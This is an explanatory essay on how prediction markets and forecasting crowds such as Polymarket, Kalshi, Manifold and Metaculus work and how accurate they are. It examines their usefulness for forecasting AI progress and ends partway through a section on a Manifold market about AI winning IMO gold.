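# How far AI strategy should rely on prediction market forecasts of AI progress

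## What is a prediction market, and what does it say about AI?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. Each contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. People trade on elections, wars, interest rates and, most of all, sport. A smaller group of contracts covers questions about artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the leading model at the end of the month, or whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) will arrive before 2030.

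Because the payout is fixed, the price of a contract also serves as a forecast. Traders who pay 30 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens are acting as if the event had about a 30% chance, and that 30% is the market probability. Funders, researchers and governments have to make decisions about AI years before they can know how fast it will advance, so a public forecast that changes with the news appeals to them.

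### From purchase to payout

A prediction market might offer a contract on whether a company will release a certain model this year. A YES share pays one dollar if it does, and a NO share pays one dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one of the two will pay, so the pair is always worth one dollar. If YES costs 30 cents, NO should cost 70. If NO were offered at 65, traders could buy both for 95 cents and be certain of collecting a dollar, and their buying would soon push the prices back up. The exchange also creates new shares in pairs. It matches a buyer who will pay 30 cents for YES with one who will pay 70 cents for NO, holds the dollar, and later pays it to whichever buyer was right.

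Now suppose a trader thinks the release has a 45% chance. A hundred YES shares cost $30 and pay $100 if the release happens, so the trader values them at $45 and buys them for an expected profit of $15. Once the shares offered at 30 cents run out, the next seller wants 32, and the price climbs. Another trader, who thinks the chance is only 20%, buys NO, which pushes the YES price back down. The price settles when nobody with money to spare sees a gain worth the trouble. Someone who stakes $10,000 moves the price further than someone who stakes $10, so the price is not a simple average of opinions.

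Traders can sell a share before the outcome is known. In April 2026 traders on Polymarket, one of the two largest exchanges, were betting on when OpenAI would announce its model GPT-5.5. Miller (2026) reported in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* that the contract for an announcement by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Someone who had bought at 64 cents could have sold at about 93 without waiting for the outcome. OpenAI released the model on the 23rd, and the price went to 100%, as Miller (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*.

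The last step is resolution, the decision under the contract's written rules on whether the event happened. Polymarket's monthly contract on which company has the best AI model is an example. The Taiwanese reporter 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, gave the prices for October 2026 on the 13th: Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% (up from about 1.5% after it launched new models) and OpenAI below 1%. Polymarket settles this contract by which company is first on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different models and vote. Google was first, according to the odds-comparison site DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). A Google share bought for 70 cents therefore paid a dollar, and an Anthropic share bought for 23 cents paid nothing. Polymarket's rival Kalshi had an October market on the same leaderboard, but its contracts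 name individual models instead of companies. None of the three models listed came first, so every YES share expired worthless.

Real YES and NO prices don't always add up to a dollar, as 30 and 70 cents do. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered contracts on the company's value when it first sold shares to the public. For the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, YES cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3, a total of $1.056. Buying NO at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling YES at 62.7, so the price of YES was between 62.7 and 68.3 cents. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5%, but other parts of the same page listed the contract at 68% and 62.8%. Readers who take a market probability from a headline seldom learn which of these figures it is, and a difference of a few points between two AI contracts may mean nothing.

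### Why a price might pool knowledge

An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) traces the case for prediction markets to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered, local and partly unspoken knowledge better than any central planner can. In AI, an engineer at a chip supplier might know that deliveries are late, a hobbyist might have noticed an unannounced model on a testing site, and a lawyer might have read the draft of an export rule. None of them would write a memo for a foundation, and none knows what the others know. But each can make money by trading, and each trade moves the price a little towards what that person knows. People who are confident and wrong lose money, which leaves them with less influence over later prices.

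*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) makes the strong claim that in a truly efficient prediction market, the price is the best predictor of the event, and no combination of polls and other information can improve on it. Some traders can be irrational, as long as rational traders, who can profit from others' mistakes, make the marginal trades that set the price. But the argument depends on the market being truly efficient, so it does not apply if informed people stay away or have too little money to correct a wrong price.

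In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a scheme for using markets to judge whether policies deliver what their backers promise. It relies on conditional markets, in which trades count only if a specified event happens. Traders would price an outcome assuming a policy passes, then price it again assuming it doesn't, and the gap between the two prices would estimate the policy's effect. For AI, a pair of markets could estimate the risk of serious accidents with and without a licensing law.

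In *Statement on Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Sunder and colleagues, 2007), 25 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and Thomas Schelling, held that using such markets as forecasting tools "could substantially improve decision making" in business and government. According to Sunstein's summary in *The Promise of Prediction Markets* (2008), they wanted American regulators to create a safe harbour for certain small-stakes markets so that people could experiment with their design.

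Trials inside institutions also raised high hopes but stayed small. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have all experimented with internal markets, according to the Asterisk essay, whose author built Google's current one. The author is still optimistic about the principle but has noticed that a story must already be big before it draws enough traders to a public market to give a useful price. This limit matters for AI safety, because the author finds evidence that markets help people monitor known risks but none that they detect new ones.

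### Exchanges, play money and crowd forecasts

People use "prediction market" for three different things. One is an exchange where people risk real money, such as Polymarket or Kalshi. The legal status of these exchanges in the United States is still in dispute. Bloomberg Law's *State Courts Up the Ante on Kalshi’s Preemption Gamble* (2025) reports that several federal district courts held that Kalshi's contracts were swaps, a kind of financial derivative under federal law, and not gambling, while new challengers turned to state courts.

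Manifold is a play-money market. Its users trade in the same way, but with points, so a bad forecast hurts their reputation and loses them no money. Any user can write a question, which the big exchanges do not allow. Manifold therefore has contracts on matters that would never attract a bookmaker, such as whether a particular blogger will mention a particular AI company.

Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market. People submit probabilities, or a probability distribution over dates if the question asks for a date, and the site combines them into a crowd forecast. Because nobody trades, having more money doesn't give a participant more influence, and nobody can profit by correcting the crowd. Hayek's argument about prices therefore doesn't apply, and the case for Metaculus has to rest on its record and its method of combining forecasts.

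### How to score a forecast

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was good. If an event with a 70% forecast doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky. Two measures address this problem because they are calculated from many forecasts.

The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Among all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The second is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives 90% to a model release, 70% to a benchmark record and 20% to a new law, and only the release happens:

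- release: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- record: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- law: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The sum is 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time, but the one confident miss accounts for nine-tenths of the sum.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a worse Brier score than one who is less well calibrated. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave all ten a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but had no idea which seven would happen. A forecaster who gave 90% to those seven and 10% to the other three was too cautious, but scores 0.01 and is far more useful to anyone who must choose among the ten.

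Both measures also depend on when a market is scored. A day before the deadline, most prices are close to 0 or 100 cents, so almost any market looks very accurate. The Asterisk article therefore scored markets at 7, 30 and 90 days before they settled. The time left until a question resolves is called its horizon, and accuracy at a one-week horizon does not show how accurate forecasts are at five years. Scores also depend on difficulty, and a platform with easy questions will have a better Brier score than one with hard questions, regardless of its users' skill.

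### The AI questions on offer

The main AI contracts are bets on which model will lead. Their prices track traders' opinions, which have swung widely. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that traders favoured OpenAI when Kalshi opened its market on the best model of 2025 in November 2024. For two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok-3, they put xAI ahead at 35%, before Google's Gemini slowly gained.

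Another group of markets covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI models. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Kalshi market on which company will top the coding table of the benchmark LiveBench on 31 December 2026. If a company Kalshi has not listed comes first, all nine contracts in the market pay nothing. On Manifold, people bet on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose hardest tier is Tier 4.

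Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus each ask a different question about AGI, so their numbers are not estimates of the same date. Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, according to the rules shown on the trading site Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, priced at 29% in April 2026, covers any publicly announced system that fits a loose description of general intelligence. Metaculus uses a third set of criteria.

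The last group of contracts covers regulation. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reports on a Polymarket contract about a federal AI safety law. Kalshi has a broader contract on AI regulation, and under the rules on Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a law counts if, for example, it limits how companies train language models or bars certain uses of them.

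| Kind | Question | Platform | Forecast | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Google first on Arena at the end of November | Polymarket | 97.25% | 24 November | DeFi Rate |
| Release date | GPT-5.5 announced by 23 April | Polymarket | 93% | 23 April | Miller |
| Benchmark | Anthropic top of LiveBench coding on 31 December | Kalshi | about 60% | 27 August | 商傳媒 |
| Maths milestone | 80% or more on FrontierMath Tier 4 in 2026 | Manifold (play money) | 98.9% | June | Manifold |
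| Valuation | Anthropic worth $1.50–1.75 trillion at its public offering | Polymarket | 65.5% | 4 November | Polymarket |
| AGI date | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | Kalshi | 44% | April | Solflare |
| AGI date | First general AI system announced | Metaculus (crowd forecast) | median 8 November 2030 | 26 October | Metaculus |
| Regulation | Federal AI safety bill becomes law by 2027 | Polymarket | 13% | 30 May | Miller |

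### The decisions at stake

A funder of AI safety research has to choose between work that would produce results soon, such as better monitoring of today's models, and work that would take longer, such as training a new generation of researchers. The choice depends on an AI timeline, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. Metaculus shows a median of 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A doctoral programme that starts in 2027 would produce its first graduates after the median date but well within the range, so the median alone is not enough to decide whether to fund it.

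Governments face the same problem with regulation. An agency that needs three years to hire experts, consult and write rules must start long before it knows whether the rules are needed. A state legislature may want to know how likely Congress is to act first. The stakes are highest for people who would commit most of their resources on the assumption that timelines are short. A foundation that spends its endowment in three years because it expects AGI in four will have nothing left if AGI takes fifteen.

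Even people who like prediction markets disagree about whether their prices should guide any of this. On the LiveBench contract, traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic while a panel of eight experts gave it a median of 35%, 商傳媒 reported, so a decision-maker would have had to choose between them. The Asterisk essay, whose author now runs a company selling AI forecasts, a competing product, argues that current AI markets are too poor in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. It cites Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI, which covers too short a period to inform any decision and is settled by a popularity vote. But the essay also counts AI among the few subjects where good prices would find serious users if someone built better markets.

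## How accurate are prediction markets in general?

Most evidence on the accuracy of prediction markets comes from elections, which attract a lot of money, have a fixed date and have polls that researchers can compare with the prices. The markets' record is good, though some of the best-known figures about it don't measure what readers tend to assume.

### The Iowa markets against the polls

The University of Iowa's business school has run the Iowa Electronic Markets since 1988. Traders may invest between $5 and $500. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the markets' prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Berg, Nelson and Rietz direct the markets they studied.

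Each contract in this comparison paid one cent for every percentage point of the vote a candidate won, so its price was a forecast of the candidate's vote share. Berg and colleagues paired each poll with the closing price on the last day of polling, before traders could have seen that poll's results. After removing third parties and undecided voters from both figures, they found that the market was closer than the poll to the final split between Democrats and Republicans 74% of the time. The market's average error was 1.82 percentage points, compared with 3.37 for the polls.

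The market was also more accurate than the polls months ahead. More than 100 days before the election, its average error was 2.65 points, compared with 4.49 for the polls, and it beat them by a statistically significant margin in all five elections. Its advantage was biggest between 66 and 100 days out, when it was closer to the result than the polls in 84% of comparisons. Most of the party conventions took place in that period. Polls usually jump after a convention and then fall back, and the Iowa prices hardly moved with them. Berg and colleagues repeated the test using averages of five polls, one comparison per day, and only polls of likely voters, and the results barely changed.

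There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the 74%. First, a poll asks people how they would vote today, so a raw poll from June is not really a forecast for November. Berg and colleagues used raw polls deliberately, partly because other fields where markets might be useful lack the long history needed to work out corrections. But a skilled forecaster would correct for the convention jump, and the study does not compare the market with such a forecaster. Second, the 964 polls cover only five election results. If traders happened to settle on the right level early in one campaign, every poll in that campaign could count as another win for the market.

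Erikson and Wlezien (2012) question whether election markets beat polls. They also point out that proponents typically cite the success of election markets to argue for prediction markets in other fields.

Trading in the 2004 vote-share market totaled only $46,237, so large sums of money don't explain why its prices were accurate.

### The 2024 election

Polymarket alone handled about $3.6 billion in bets on who would win the 2024 presidential election. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the campaign. On PredictIt, a small exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance. The share was 78% on Kalshi and lowest, at 67%, on Polymarket, the largest exchange.

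"Better than chance" means roughly that the price was on the right side of 50 cents. A contract at 51 cents and one at 99 cents get the same credit if the event happens. If an exchange listed only contracts priced at 67 cents, and 67% of those events happened, its prices would be perfectly calibrated but it would score only 67%. The percentages depend heavily on which questions an exchange lists. Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered many contracts on exact winning margins or on whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech, and these were the least accurate, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). After Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, although PredictIt was still more accurate. Markets with more trading were no more accurate.

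The exchanges' scores are not from the same point in time. In a revised abstract, Clinton and Huang say PredictIt's 93% is from the eve of the election, when forecasting is easiest, while the other two figures are averages across all active political markets.

In *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Kalshi spokesman Jack Such told DL News that calibration was the true way to measure accuracy and that Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate" by that standard. Clinton replied that the paper was less about accuracy than about prices on different exchanges, which did not behave as if traders were responding to the same news. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Trump and a Harris contract did not add up to a dollar. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise one day tended to reverse the next. Contracts on a Democratic win by 6 to 7 points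 and a Republican win by 6 to 7 points sometimes rose or fell together.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, judge the markets much more favourably for the same election, partly using data that Kalshi supplied. They averaged daily Brier scores over the final month of the national race. Polymarket was best at 0.166, and Kalshi scored 0.185. PredictIt, which did best by Clinton and Huang's measure, was the worst of the five betting sources at 0.219. All five beat the three leading poll-based models, which scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

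This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from a single event. The big exchanges put Donald Trump's chances at 57% to 60% on average that month, and the models put them at 50% or 51%. A forecaster who said 58% every day scores 0.176 because Trump won, but would have scored 0.336 if he had lost, and the models would then have scored better. Having thirty daily scores does not help, since they all refer to the same result. Berg and Rietz stress in *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market* (2019) that one result is not enough to test a probability.

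Crane and Strumpf's figures for the smaller races are more useful because there were more results to predict. In 19 Senate races, Kalshi and Polymarket both scored 0.090 (lower is better), barely ahead of the model from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight at 0.094. In 24 House districts, FiveThirtyEight did clearly better than Kalshi, scoring 0.192 against 0.241. Someone who had used the model to bet against Kalshi's House prices would have made 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees. Those contracts had been open for only six days and had attracted $236,000 in total. Crane and Strumpf think thin trading explains Kalshi's poor result, but concede that the sample is too small to rule out bad luck.

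The inefficiency that worries Clinton and Huang is real but small. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's, which matters to a professional trader but would change almost no policy. The price reversals are a better reason for caution, because they mean that a one-day jump in price may have nothing to do with news.

### Does more trading make prices better?

Dan Schwarz, who wrote the Asterisk essay mentioned earlier, tested the big exchanges' main argument, that more money makes markets more accurate. His AI forecasting company, FutureSearch, stands to gain if markets perform poorly.

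Schwarz began with about 194,000 markets, which included everything on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to 8 March 2026 and a sample of older Kalshi markets. Schwarz then removed categories such as sport, cryptocurrency, weather, share prices and entertainment, which left 13,500. FutureSearch's own tools sorted these by the benefit they might offer: monitoring risks, interpreting news, planning around policy, holding leaders to their claims, or producing new information. Schwarz adjusted the criteria until the sorting looked right. This left 6,797 "useful" markets, of which 5,703 had resolved. The "useful" group excludes election markets because Schwarz thinks polls already give good odds and doubts that anyone would act differently if a party's chance of winning the Senate were 45% rather than 41%.

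For each resolved market, Schwarz took the midpoint between the buying and selling prices 7, 30 and 90 days before it settled. Schwarz scored these prices using the Brier score and a weighted calibration error, which groups markets by price and averages the gap between each group's price and the share of its events that happened. A market open for only six weeks has no 90-day price, so the results for 7, 30 and 90 days cover different sets of questions.

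Markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. This was true on both exchanges, and for both useful and useless markets. In shorter markets, Schwarz found no statistically significant relationship, and offers two guesses why. Heavily traded short markets may be on entertaining subjects that attract poorly informed bettors, and experts need time to join. Or the volume may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each, so the price doesn't combine many people's judgments. A third possibility is that most of the relevant facts are public in a market's last few weeks, so more trading can do little to improve the price. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The finding for long markets is also a correlation. Subjects that attract money for months may be the ones journalists cover best,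 and that coverage could explain the accuracy.

The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and then stopped improving. Their accuracy has since fallen slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Schwarz connects the lack of improvement with where people bet their money. Trading in useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and had fallen to about $466 million by the time of the study, while the amount bet on the median market fell from $81,000 to $42,000. The exchanges kept growing, but sport made up about 90% of Kalshi's volume, and the bettors it attracted did not move on to questions about policy or risk.

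Schwarz's comparison over time assumes that the questions stayed equally difficult, but they may not have. Schwarz says many of the 2025 policy markets were bets on what an unpredictable Trump administration would do next, so equally skilled traders could have scored worse. Schwarz also could not find enough matching questions to compare the exchanges with Manifold or Metaculus, and concludes that the operators have yet to demonstrate that their exchanges are more accurate than older methods.

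### What 70 cents means in different subjects

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) has the largest sample of these studies, with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. It finds that a given price does not mean the same thing in politics as in sport or weather.

Le's method treats a price as odds. A price of 70 cents is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Le then looks for the power to which those odds must be raised to match how often the events happened:

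corrected odds = (price ÷ (1 − price))^b

If b is 1, the prices were accurate. If b is above 1, they were too close to 50%, so favourites won more often than their prices implied and outsiders less often. If b is below 1, the prices were too extreme. The full formula also has a constant for any general tilt towards YES or NO. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before resolution, b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents corresponds to odds of about 2.3 to 1, and raising 2.3 to the power of 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7 to 1. If the constant is near zero, such a contract therefore had about an 83% chance of resolving YES.

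| Subject (Kalshi) | Average calibration error, in percentage points | Brier score | b, 2 days to 1 week ahead | b, more than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11.7 | 0.119 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Entertainment | 2.2 | 0.160 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Finance | 1.6 | 0.156 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 1.6 | 0.172 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Sport | 0.8 | 0.185 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.7 | 0.174 | 1.12 | 1.36 |

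Politics has by far the worst calibration in the table but also the best Brier score. Political traders were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but set the prices for the two too close together. Sports traders got their percentages almost exactly right, but on games that were hard to predict. An error like the one in politics does less harm than it seems, because a reader who knows about it can correct for it.

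The table also shows why Kalshi's spokesman could call the exchange almost perfectly calibrated. Two-thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data were on sport, where the claim is close to true, so an average across the whole exchange mostly reflects those trades. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites two more studies that found differences between topics on Polymarket, and warns against relying on a single calibration curve for all markets.

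Le's corrections are less precise than the number of trades would suggest, because thousands of trades can depend on one election result. When Le allowed for this, the margins of error grew about fiftyfold. About half of the variation in b across Le's categories was noise. The finding about politics still held, and it also appears on Polymarket, where b averages 1.45. Le suspects that committed partisans on both sides keep political prices near the middle, but cannot confirm this from the data. The pattern may also not last, so a correction estimated from past elections could fail at the next one.

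### Is a price an average belief?

The economist Charles Manski argued in 2006 that a market price need not equal the traders' average belief, even if everyone trades sensibly, though people often describe it as what the crowd believes. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises his objection and the reply to it.

Manski assumed that traders care only about expected profit and therefore stake all their money on whichever side they think is underpriced. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each. Thirty of them think an event has a 95% chance, and seventy think it has a 25% chance. At a price of 30 cents, the thirty optimists spend $3,000 on YES and get 10,000 shares. The seventy pessimists spend $7,000 on NO at 70 cents and also get 10,000 shares. Supply matches demand, so the price stays at 30 cents, although the average belief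 is 46%.

The price would be the same if the optimists thought the chance was 35%, because they would still bet all their money on YES. The 30% price shows only that 30% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 30%. The average belief could be anywhere from 9%, if the optimists are barely above 30% and the pessimists are at zero, to 51%, if the optimists are certain and the pessimists are barely below 30%.

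Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in the same year that real traders don't bet everything on a small edge. They assumed logarithmic utility, which means that losing half one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. A trader like this bets more the further the price is from their own belief. With wealth w, belief q and a price of p, the best number of YES shares to hold is

w × (q − p) ÷ (p × (1 − p))

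where a negative number means buying NO. Purchases of YES and NO must balance, and they do so only if p is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. In the example, where everyone has $100, the price would be 46 cents.

The dispute is therefore about how people bet, and the reply makes it reasonable, though not exact, to read prices as probabilities. Even under the more favorable assumption, the average is weighted by money. That helps if the people with the most at stake also know the most, and the evidence on this is mixed. Crane and Strumpf found that on Kalshi in 2024, traders who had made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. The direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the areas they lived in, so they evidently were not betting on the candidate they liked. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But Le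 found that in Kalshi's political markets the prices of large trades were less accurate than those of small ones, with a b of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. On Polymarket the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

### The "truth machine" claim

Schwarz reports that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called it "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now", and that Kalshi's Tarek Mansour advertises prediction markets as "quintessential truth machines". After the American midterm elections of November 2026, both companies announced that the favourite had won in 98% of races.

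Most of those races were never in doubt. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) cites a Reason Foundation analysis that split Kalshi's races by whether anyone had published a poll, a rough sign that the race was close. Kalshi's favourite won 99% of the 344 races without polls and 89% of the 210 races with them. That is still a strong result, but as in Clinton and Huang's study, a hit rate counts a correct favourite the same whether the market gave it a 55% or a 95% chance.

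Markets look less impressive when compared with other forecasts. According to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), a New York Times analysis found that the markets did no better than forecasts built on polls and other indicators for most of the campaign, and moved ahead only near election day, when the polls were out of date. Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that the poll-based site FiftyPlusOne was better calibrated than either exchange, though Morris writes for that site. However, Williams (2026) found in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets largely outdid late polls at picking the winners of several key races. These results are compatible, because markets are better than raw polls, as the Iowa study found, and quickly reflect late news, but a good statistical model can match them for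 much of a campaign.

Prediction markets also had some famous misses in 2026. In August, a candidate in Wisconsin lost after Kalshi's traders had given them a 95% chance of winning. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026). She is correct, and one upset proves very little. Trump's victory in 2024 likewise proved very little in the markets' favour, although it greatly improved their reputation. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) cites further surprises in Brazil and Serbia. A list of upsets can't show whether favourites lost more often than their prices implied, because it leaves out the favourites who won at similar prices.

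This record supports treating the price in a heavily traded market as a respectable but fallible forecast, about as good as the best alternative where a good one exists.

### From elections and sport to technology

None of these studies measures accuracy on technology separately. Le's six categories leave it out, and on Polymarket Le classified technology launches as "Other", along with celebrity gossip and meme markets. The pattern in other subjects can't simply be extended to technology, because when Le removed one subject from the data and tried to predict its errors from the other five, the predictions were poor. Correcting an AI contract priced at 70 cents to 83% because political prices behave that way would therefore be a guess.

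Le attributes the good calibration of prediction markets in sport to information that is public, numerical and constantly updated, such as scores, player statistics and injury reports. Similar information is available for a contract on which model will be first on a public leaderboard next week. Inflation and unemployment are also favourable subjects for markets, because the government publishes the figures every month, they have a long history, and many experts are paid to predict them. Kalshi's markets on these figures have been at least as accurate as Bloomberg's survey of professional forecasters, according to research that Crane and Strumpf cite.

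People forecasting whether a new technology will reach some threshold in five years have no season of similar events to learn from. Each milestone happens only once, so nobody can check whether past prices on it were calibrated. Even sports markets are no longer well calibrated more than a month ahead, where their b rises to 1.74.

Kalshi's markets on the COVID-19 pandemic covered a scientific subject and had sound questions but few traders. They ran weekly on case numbers and vaccinations, much as advocates of prediction markets had recommended. Asterisk reports that they drew about $8,000 each. In December 2021, a week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that Germany would have more than 35,000 cases, and cases then exceeded that number.

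## How well have markets and forecasting crowds predicted AI progress?

The large studies of market accuracy don't report results for AI questions separately, so evidence on AI comes from smaller sources. The most systematic reviews date from 2023 and cover Metaculus's crowd forecasts. The evidence on Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold is limited to individual cases.

### The Metaculus reviews of 2023

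A critic calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for some of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions on AI and called that "near chance", since always answering 50% scores 0.25. Three Metaculus staff members replied with a review of all 64 such questions that had resolved, which had drawn 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The crowd's score was 0.207. A second forecast that Metaculus calculates, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

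Metaculus's score of 0.207 is better than it looks, because even a forecaster who knows an event's true chance, p, has an expected Brier score of p × (1 − p). For events with a 70% chance, that is the 0.21 calculated earlier, slightly worse than Metaculus's score. To average 0.207, a crowd must make a fair number of forecasts well away from 50% and mostly get them right.

Another 88 questions asked for a number or a date. The staff scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a whole range of answers. They rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

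CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the crowd's probability that the answer is at most x, and the second term is 1 if the answer turned out to be at most x and 0 if not. The formula treats the forecast as a yes-or-no question at every point of the range and averages the Brier scores. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.096, while a forecaster who spread the probability evenly over each range would have scored 0.172, so the crowd's forecasts contained real information about AI.

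We can learn little from the scores about how far ahead it had that information. Metaculus averages a forecast's score over the life of the question, so the score of 0.207 combines early guesses with forecasts from the final days.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested whether the crowd's forecasts tended to err in one direction. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Prieto worked, had commissioned the tournament in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly by June 2023. For each of those 69, Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's final forecast at which the true value fell. If a crowd has no bias, the true values are spread evenly across the percentiles.

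Across all 69 questions, the crowd's forecasts showed little overall bias, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of papers in various subfields. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could have been chance. When the crowd overestimated, it tended to miss by a wide margin, with the true value falling below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

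Prieto doubts that the questions that weren't about tests measured AI progress very well, so they may not show that AI falls short of expectations outside tests. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Prieto also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions, which found weak evidence that the crowd expected faster progress than occurred.

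About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a forecast that spread probability evenly across the possible outcomes, but their average score was well below the site's average for questions of this type, despite the prize money. Accuracy was no worse on questions with a horizon of about two years than on those with a horizon of less than a year. Most of these questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so the results reflect crowd forecasts of an earlier, slower period of AI progress.

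### Why a few dozen questions can't settle calibration

Metaculus's staff tested how much luck could affect their result. They treated the crowd's average forecast on each question as the true probability and repeatedly drew random outcomes for the 64 questions. The forecasts were therefore perfectly calibrated by construction, yet they scored worse than the real score of 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. A perfectly calibrated crowd might get the real score, but a moderately miscalibrated one could easily get it too.

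A simpler case shows how large the uncertainty is. Suppose a crowd gives all 64 questions a 70% chance and is perfectly calibrated. If the outcomes are independent, the share that comes true has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 64) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. In 95% of cases, between 59% and 81% of the events would happen. Real forecasts are spread over the whole scale, which leaves six or seven questions for each tenth of it, and one or two lucky results can make such a group look well or badly calibrated.

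The outcomes of AI questions are also correlated. A better training method can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same month, and a chip shortage can delay many projects at once. If ρ is the average correlation between the outcomes of two questions, the variance of the share that comes true is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the outcomes were independent. With 64 questions and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the variance is 7.3 times as large, which is equivalent to having only about nine independent questions. The 95% range then runs from about 40% to 100%. Metaculus's simulation assumed independent outcomes, so it understates how much luck could have mattered.

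Adding more questions of the same kind helps little. Even a thousand questions with the same ρ would provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones. Researchers need questions from different years and on different subjects, so that a single breakthrough doesn't decide most of them.

### The Olympiad gold medal

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In February 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly disagreed about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard. Christiano put the chance by the 2025 contest at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* is based on this disagreement. It resolves YES if either of them acknowledges that an AI built before the contest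 has reached that standard.

The price jumped in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard. Manifold users were buying YES at 81% around New Year 2025, and the price was 82% in about May. It had fallen to 45% just before the contest in July.

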